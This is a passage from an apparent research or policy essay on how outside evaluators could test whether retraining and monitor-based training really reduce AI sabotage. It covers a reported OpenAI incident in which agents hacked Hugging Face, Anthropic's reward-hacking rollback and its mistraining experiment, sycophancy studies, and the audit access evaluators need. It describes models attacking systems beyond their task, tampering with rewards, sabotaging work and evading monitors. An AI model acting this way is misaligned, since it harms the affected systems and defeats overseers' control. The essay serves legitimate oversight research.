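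OpenAI had also seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI doesn't give. If there were 300 comparable, independent sessions and the monitor would have detected every serious case, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent if there were 30,000.

#### The Hugging Face incident

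OpenAI took the main model out of use instead of repairing it. For other models, it plans a training-based defence, extending reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour to more of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, adds that new graders will score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. These plans address the behaviour behind the incident, but OpenAI does not report how often that behaviour occurs before and after such training.

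OpenAI's most impressive figure comes from changing a model's prompt and software, with no reported change to its weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for customers. (The technical report refers to the software of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while the summary refers to ChatGPT's.) An outsider who compared a research model in its original test setup with a retrained model in a customer product could easily mistake the effect of the prompt and software for an effect of the training.

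OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate by applying the monitor to records of a known incident, after improving the monitor for the kinds of behaviour involved. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the estimate about how well the monitor would detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

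OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, which counts as useful work lost in the total burden of a defence. The pause gave OpenAI time to make changes but does not show whether they worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the incident separately, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, before it made these changes.

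#### Anthropic's rollback and deliberate mistraining

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a version of the new classifier to them. Training on a monitor's scores can reward models for evading the monitor, so Anthropic modified this version to avoid that. It reports no measurement of whether the modification works.

The post also says that in February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run for its model Mythos Preview, including notes to a reviewer on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company then returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the environments before resuming training. Without those changes, the same rewards could have taught the model the same habits again. Anthropic doesn't say how often these habits appeared before or after the rollback, and outsiders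 never had access to either checkpoint.

Anthropic's best evidence about the effect of training comes from an experiment that made a model's behavior worse instead of better. Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where models could cheat, then tested it in simulated security incidents. The trained model attacked simulated systems outside its task and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models all misbehaved less.

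This comparison is much cleaner than those an outsider can make after an incident, because Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed and kept the earlier weights. It supports Anthropic's view that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether fixing the environments would cure a model that had already learned to misbehave. The model was also trained only on flawed environments, which probably exaggerates the effect they have in an ordinary training run, where there are fewer of them.

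### What an outsider can attribute to the retraining

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed. To separate the effects, someone has to test the old and new weights with both the old and the new system prompt, and with the filters on and off. An outsider may be able to do some of this through an API that lets customers write their own system prompt. But if one training run combined a new reward with new data, only the developer can repeat the run without one of them. Chen and colleagues could compare training methods in their automated mitigation experiments because they controlled every run.

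Researchers can isolate the causes more easily in open-weight models. Meta made Llama 3.3 70B from the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but updated the later training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell roughly tenfold between the two versions, while the share of internal components involved in both sycophancy and lying barely changed. The update made sycophancy rarer without removing the mechanism the researchers associated with it. In a similar pair, the updated model, Zephyr-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B.

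Meta's update may have changed many things at once, so the researchers also trained two small models specifically against sycophancy, using 1,000 preference pairs. The sycophancy rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent in a Mistral model but only from 52 to 28 per cent in a Gemma model. The researchers gave other copies of the models the same kind of training on neutral pairs, to check that training alone wasn't affecting the internal measurements. An outsider can't add a control like this to a closed developer's update afterwards.

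#### Cases that may be in the training data

Once an incident is public, its prompts and transcripts can end up in later training data. Developers also build tests from their incidents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and may train on similar material. A new snapshot may then behave perfectly in the reported case because it has learned that case. Similarly, when Anthropic trained on prompts close to its blackmail test, results improved on that test but not on a separate assessment.

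Unpublished prompts are a better test, but the provider can see every prompt an evaluator sends through its API, so the evaluator should save some unused prompts for each later update. The evaluator can also vary how closely the prompts resemble the public case. If the improvement shrinks steadily as the prompts become less similar, the model has probably learned to handle only cases like the public one.

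#### Snapshots that disappear

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Safety concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI can withdraw versions used only in ChatGPT much faster, as it did with the faulty GPT-4o. It withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest from the API in February 2026 and scheduled the original GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024 for removal that October. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access to a withdrawn model.

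An evaluator that waits for an incident may have no old model left to test. To prepare, it can run a broad set of prompts on each important snapshot while the snapshot is still available, and save the full answers. If someone later discovers a new kind of failure, judges can search the saved answers for it, as long as the original prompts gave the model a chance to fail that way.

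## What access would allow a direct test, and who has it?

Comparing snapshots works only when a developer has already retrained a model for its own reasons. In a direct test, the developer would train a copy of the model at an evaluator's request, on cases the evaluator chose. The evaluator would not need to hold the weights or see the training code. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the access they have announced doesn't appear to include ordering a training run.

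### The minimum test

1. The two sides agree in writing on the snapshot, the developer's training method and settings, the monitor, the number of runs and the steps at which to save checkpoints.
2. The evaluator supplies the training cases and the rule for scoring the results, and keeps a separate set of jobs to itself.
3. The developer trains a copy of the model that never goes into use.
4. The evaluator tests the checkpoints on the held-back jobs, with judges who work independently of the monitor.

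Some of the held-back jobs should be of a kind that the training cases did not include. In the invented example of two models that wrote evaluation code and cleaned data, after training on evaluation code, one model sabotaged 2 per cent of its data-cleaning jobs and the other sabotaged 20 per cent. An evaluator could give either model 100 data-cleaning jobs and conclude that the training had not carried over to data cleaning if the model sabotaged ten or more of them. This rule would give the wrong answer less than once in 400 tests of either model.

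A real test takes ten training runs, with five seeds for the real scores and five for shuffled scores as a control. It takes one more if the developer first has to train a copy of the model to sabotage. If the evaluator tests each of the ten trained copies on 200 jobs and a judge needs 15 minutes per job, judging takes 500 hours, or about 21 working days for three people.

The evaluator's prompts run on the developer's computers, so the developer could read the held-back jobs and train on them. It should therefore finalize all the checkpoints before the evaluator sends the first prompt. An evaluator could also pick its test jobs after seeing the results, so to protect the developer, it can hand over a cryptographic hash of its test set before training starts. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals practically nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them.

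In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) treat secrecy as a problem for both the evaluator and the model's owner. They add that the evaluator may need assurance that what the owner supplies is accurate. In a direct test, most of that assurance has to come from training records.

### Records that show what the developer ran

| Possible departure from the plan | Record that would reveal it |
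|---|---|
| The developer trains a different model | A hash of the starting weights, compared with a hash of the weights in use |
| It changes the cases or scores | Hashes of the training files, and the monitor's raw score for every output |
| It uses different settings | The training code, the settings file and a log of every step |
| It makes several attempts and hands over the best | A complete list of the jobs on its computers, with the processor time each one used |
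| It alters a checkpoint later | A hash of each checkpoint from the moment the developer saved it |

Comparing outputs cannot replace hashing the weights, because two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. Someone the evaluator trusts has to compute the hash on the machines that serve the model.

A dishonest developer could also forge a log. The evaluator can guard against this by having parts of the run repeated from saved checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints divide a run into 40 segments and the developer falsified four of them. Repeating five segments at random would give a 43 per cent chance of exposing at least one falsified segment. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require repeating 21 segments, about half the run. Large training runs often don't repeat exactly, because small rounding differences build up, so the developer and evaluator also have to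 agree on how much difference to accept.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four assurance levels for audits, ranked by how little the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. A direct test today would therefore still depend partly on the developer's good faith, although hashes and repeated segments would make cheating harder.

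They also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a training-based defence, the conditions would include the snapshot, the monitor and the training method. A result for one snapshot should lapse when the developer replaces that snapshot.

### Four ways to provide the access

#### A private fine-tuning interface

The developer could offer a few evaluators a fine-tuning service for its newest model that doesn't reject sensitive training data. They could then follow up a surprising result the same day, without explaining each experiment to the developer.

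Charnock and colleagues describe the leak risks. An evaluator's training data can show others how to get past a model's safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. If the interface also returns probabilities, an outsider may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. The usual protections are to keep the weights on the developer's servers, close accounts automatically after an agreed period and record every operation. Building all this takes staff time that a developer may not have.

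The greatest weakness of using an interface to test a defence is that it probably offers a standard training method. If the developer uses a different method, the evaluator has not tested the developer's defence.

#### Jobs that the developer runs

The developer could instead run each job with its own training code, which would test its actual method without disclosing it. This takes engineers' time and computing power, and the evaluator has to wait for every run. The developer also sees the evaluator's secret training cases and could use them for later models, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them. The training records are especially important here because this arrangement gives the developer the most opportunities to influence the result.

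#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware. It runs a program that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter, and it can sign a statement identifying the program that ran. The developer could load its weights and training code, the evaluator could load its cases and test jobs, and the enclave would release only the agreed results. With the signed statement, the evaluator would have to rely much less on the developer's logs, as long as both sides had checked the program beforehand.

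Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, an enclave is probably more practical for training a small adapter than for a long round of reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

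#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work at the developer's offices, where they can read the training code and question the engineers. They are the most likely to notice a problem the plan did not anticipate, such as a second reward that works against the monitor's reward.

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having their own employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both could make evaluations worse, because an engineer may speak less freely with an observer in the room, and an evaluator who has seen only one company's training has nothing to compare it with.

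Evaluators are harder to keep independent when they work inside a company that chooses them and may also pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

The best arrangement available now is probably for the developer to run the jobs while embedded evaluators watch. The evaluators could check the settings on the spot and choose which segments to repeat, and the training code would stay on the developer's premises.

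### What the standards ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues propose one access level for each.

| Level | Main forms of access to the model | Time | Use in testing a training-based defence |
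|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Prompts, checkpoints from training, a version without training to refuse, written reasoning, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | Testing the model before and after training that the developer chose to do |
| AL2 (state of the art) | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities and control over sampling | At least 20 business days | Training on caught cases |
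| AL3 (more innovative) | Also fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and full access to gradients and internal activity | More than 20 business days | Training on a monitor's scores |

These levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where an evaluator fine-tunes a model to bring out abilities it might be hiding. That purpose explains why, even at AL3, the evaluator receives details about the training data but not the developer's training code. This gap matters for control because the evaluator can train the model in its own way and still not know what the developer's training would do.

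A developer-run test needs little more than AL1, because the evaluator only has to prompt checkpoints, which AL1 already allows. The developer would also have to commit to a particular training run, and none of the three access levels includes such a commitment.

The Code also requires evaluations to examine how well a developer's safety measures work, including under adversarial pressure. If a developer counts training on a monitor's scores among its safety measures, an evaluator could argue that the Code requires a test of that training. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the Code is open to interpretation, and a developer could reply that testing the finished model is enough.

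AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum recommends fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what harm users could do by training it. But as public fine-tuning services close, a growing number of models no longer meet that condition, and models that a company uses only internally never did. Developers still train these models and may rely on that training as a defence.

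The general wording of AEF-1 is a better basis for a request. If the characteristic being evaluated is how a model responds to training, access without any training can hardly be enough. A recommendation tied to the developer's own claims would be clearer still. It would require a company that says its training reduces sabotage to let someone test that training, whether or not the company sells fine-tuning to customers.

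### What evaluators have received

#### Before the embedded programmes

Evaluations have usually been much shorter than the Code's 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. A week would be too short for the judging in the invented test above, even without the training.

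The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August went deeper, but its terms were narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) adds that the researchers at first had only two days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

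Those terms were enough to reconstruct past events, but not to test how the model responds to training, because the researchers couldn't even send it a prompt.

#### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier companies give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

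Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation is the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which lets evaluators "watch models take shape in training" and talk directly to staff. Watching a training run does not by itself let evaluators choose what goes into it. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

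OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, including Transluce and Goodfire, research laboratories that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks, and Mother Jones describes most of the limits.

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
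|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
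| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training runs, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Depending on the task, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. This is far more than an outsider has after an incident. METR could compare checkpoints from a real reinforcement-learning run and find out which rewards the model received between them. That would come close to a direct test. But the list that ITPro quotes doesn't include the right to start a run. Unless METR can start one, it can't repeat the training with the monitor's scores removed, so it can't separate their effect from everything else the model learned.

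METR's October proposal would probably have covered the access needed for a direct test. It asked for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, like that of an employee "studying similar questions". An employee studying whether training removes sabotage would train a model and then test it for sabotage.

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz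 (2026) agrees with the critics but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

#### Money and publication

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run and has discussed pilots that METR and others would fund themselves. Independent funding is harder when the evaluation involves training, since a non-profit can fund its own staff far more easily than ten training runs on a frontier model. If the developer donates the computing power, it can decide how many runs the evaluator gets.

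The companies and their evaluators have also argued over publication. Reuters' sources said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

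A direct test should cause fewer disputes than most evaluations because its main results, a few rates of sabotage before and after training, reveal little about how the developer trains its models. The developer and the evaluator could agree before the first run that the evaluator will publish those rates whatever they are, and that only the description of the method will be open to redaction.

### What the law requires

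The strongest legal basis may come from the EU. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and further technical means "including source code". In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, analysed draft rules that would specify this access for the European Commission. The draft rules list access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Some employees can train models, so under that wording the Commission could plausibly demand a training run. But the rules concern the Commission's powers and would not by themselves give independent researchers any access.

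American law offers less. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law requires companies to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Bugs that accumulated slowly in research code would be even less likely to qualify. California's governor approved another law, SB 1119, in September 2026, but it deals with children's safety and companion chatbots. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require frontier AI companies to undergo audits. This would help evaluators gain access, but whether they could order training would depend on how the law or its regulator defined an audit.

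### Can data and computing power replace access?

Companies have good reasons to resist giving deeper access, but evaluators might need less of it if they had more of another resource. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, the small neural network that carries out the audit. On two of their tasks, they measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

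| Task | Models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe; deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access; with outputs alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.5 |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average |

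In the lie-detection task, more data partly made up for missing access. AUROC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98, and deeper layers added little. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify all the resources together, instead of access alone.

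Their results also suggest that testing a monitor or a defence on familiar cases can be misleading. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. More data often slightly lowered the score on other kinds, possibly because the probes adapted too closely to the first kind.

This is a serious reply to demands for maximum access, but it does not extend to training. The study compares levels of access ranging from a model's outputs to its internal activations. The researchers leave weights and training data to future work, and no evaluator in the study changes a model and observes the result. In the fairness task, more queries could replace deeper access because the auditor could find the answer by averaging enough outputs. A model's response to training is more like the second task, where a probe with access only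 to outputs did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Internal activations might help evaluators predict that response, but evaluators can't assume that activations would be as informative as a training run.

The same method could measure how much a training run helps an evaluator. On open-weight models, researchers could add the number of permitted training runs as a fourth resource and score each evaluator on how well it predicts the sabotage that remains after the real defence. If one small run improved the forecast as much as 100,000 extra prompts, evaluators would know to ask for training runs first. Developers would have a good argument for offering access that is easier to provide if the runs hardly improved the forecast.
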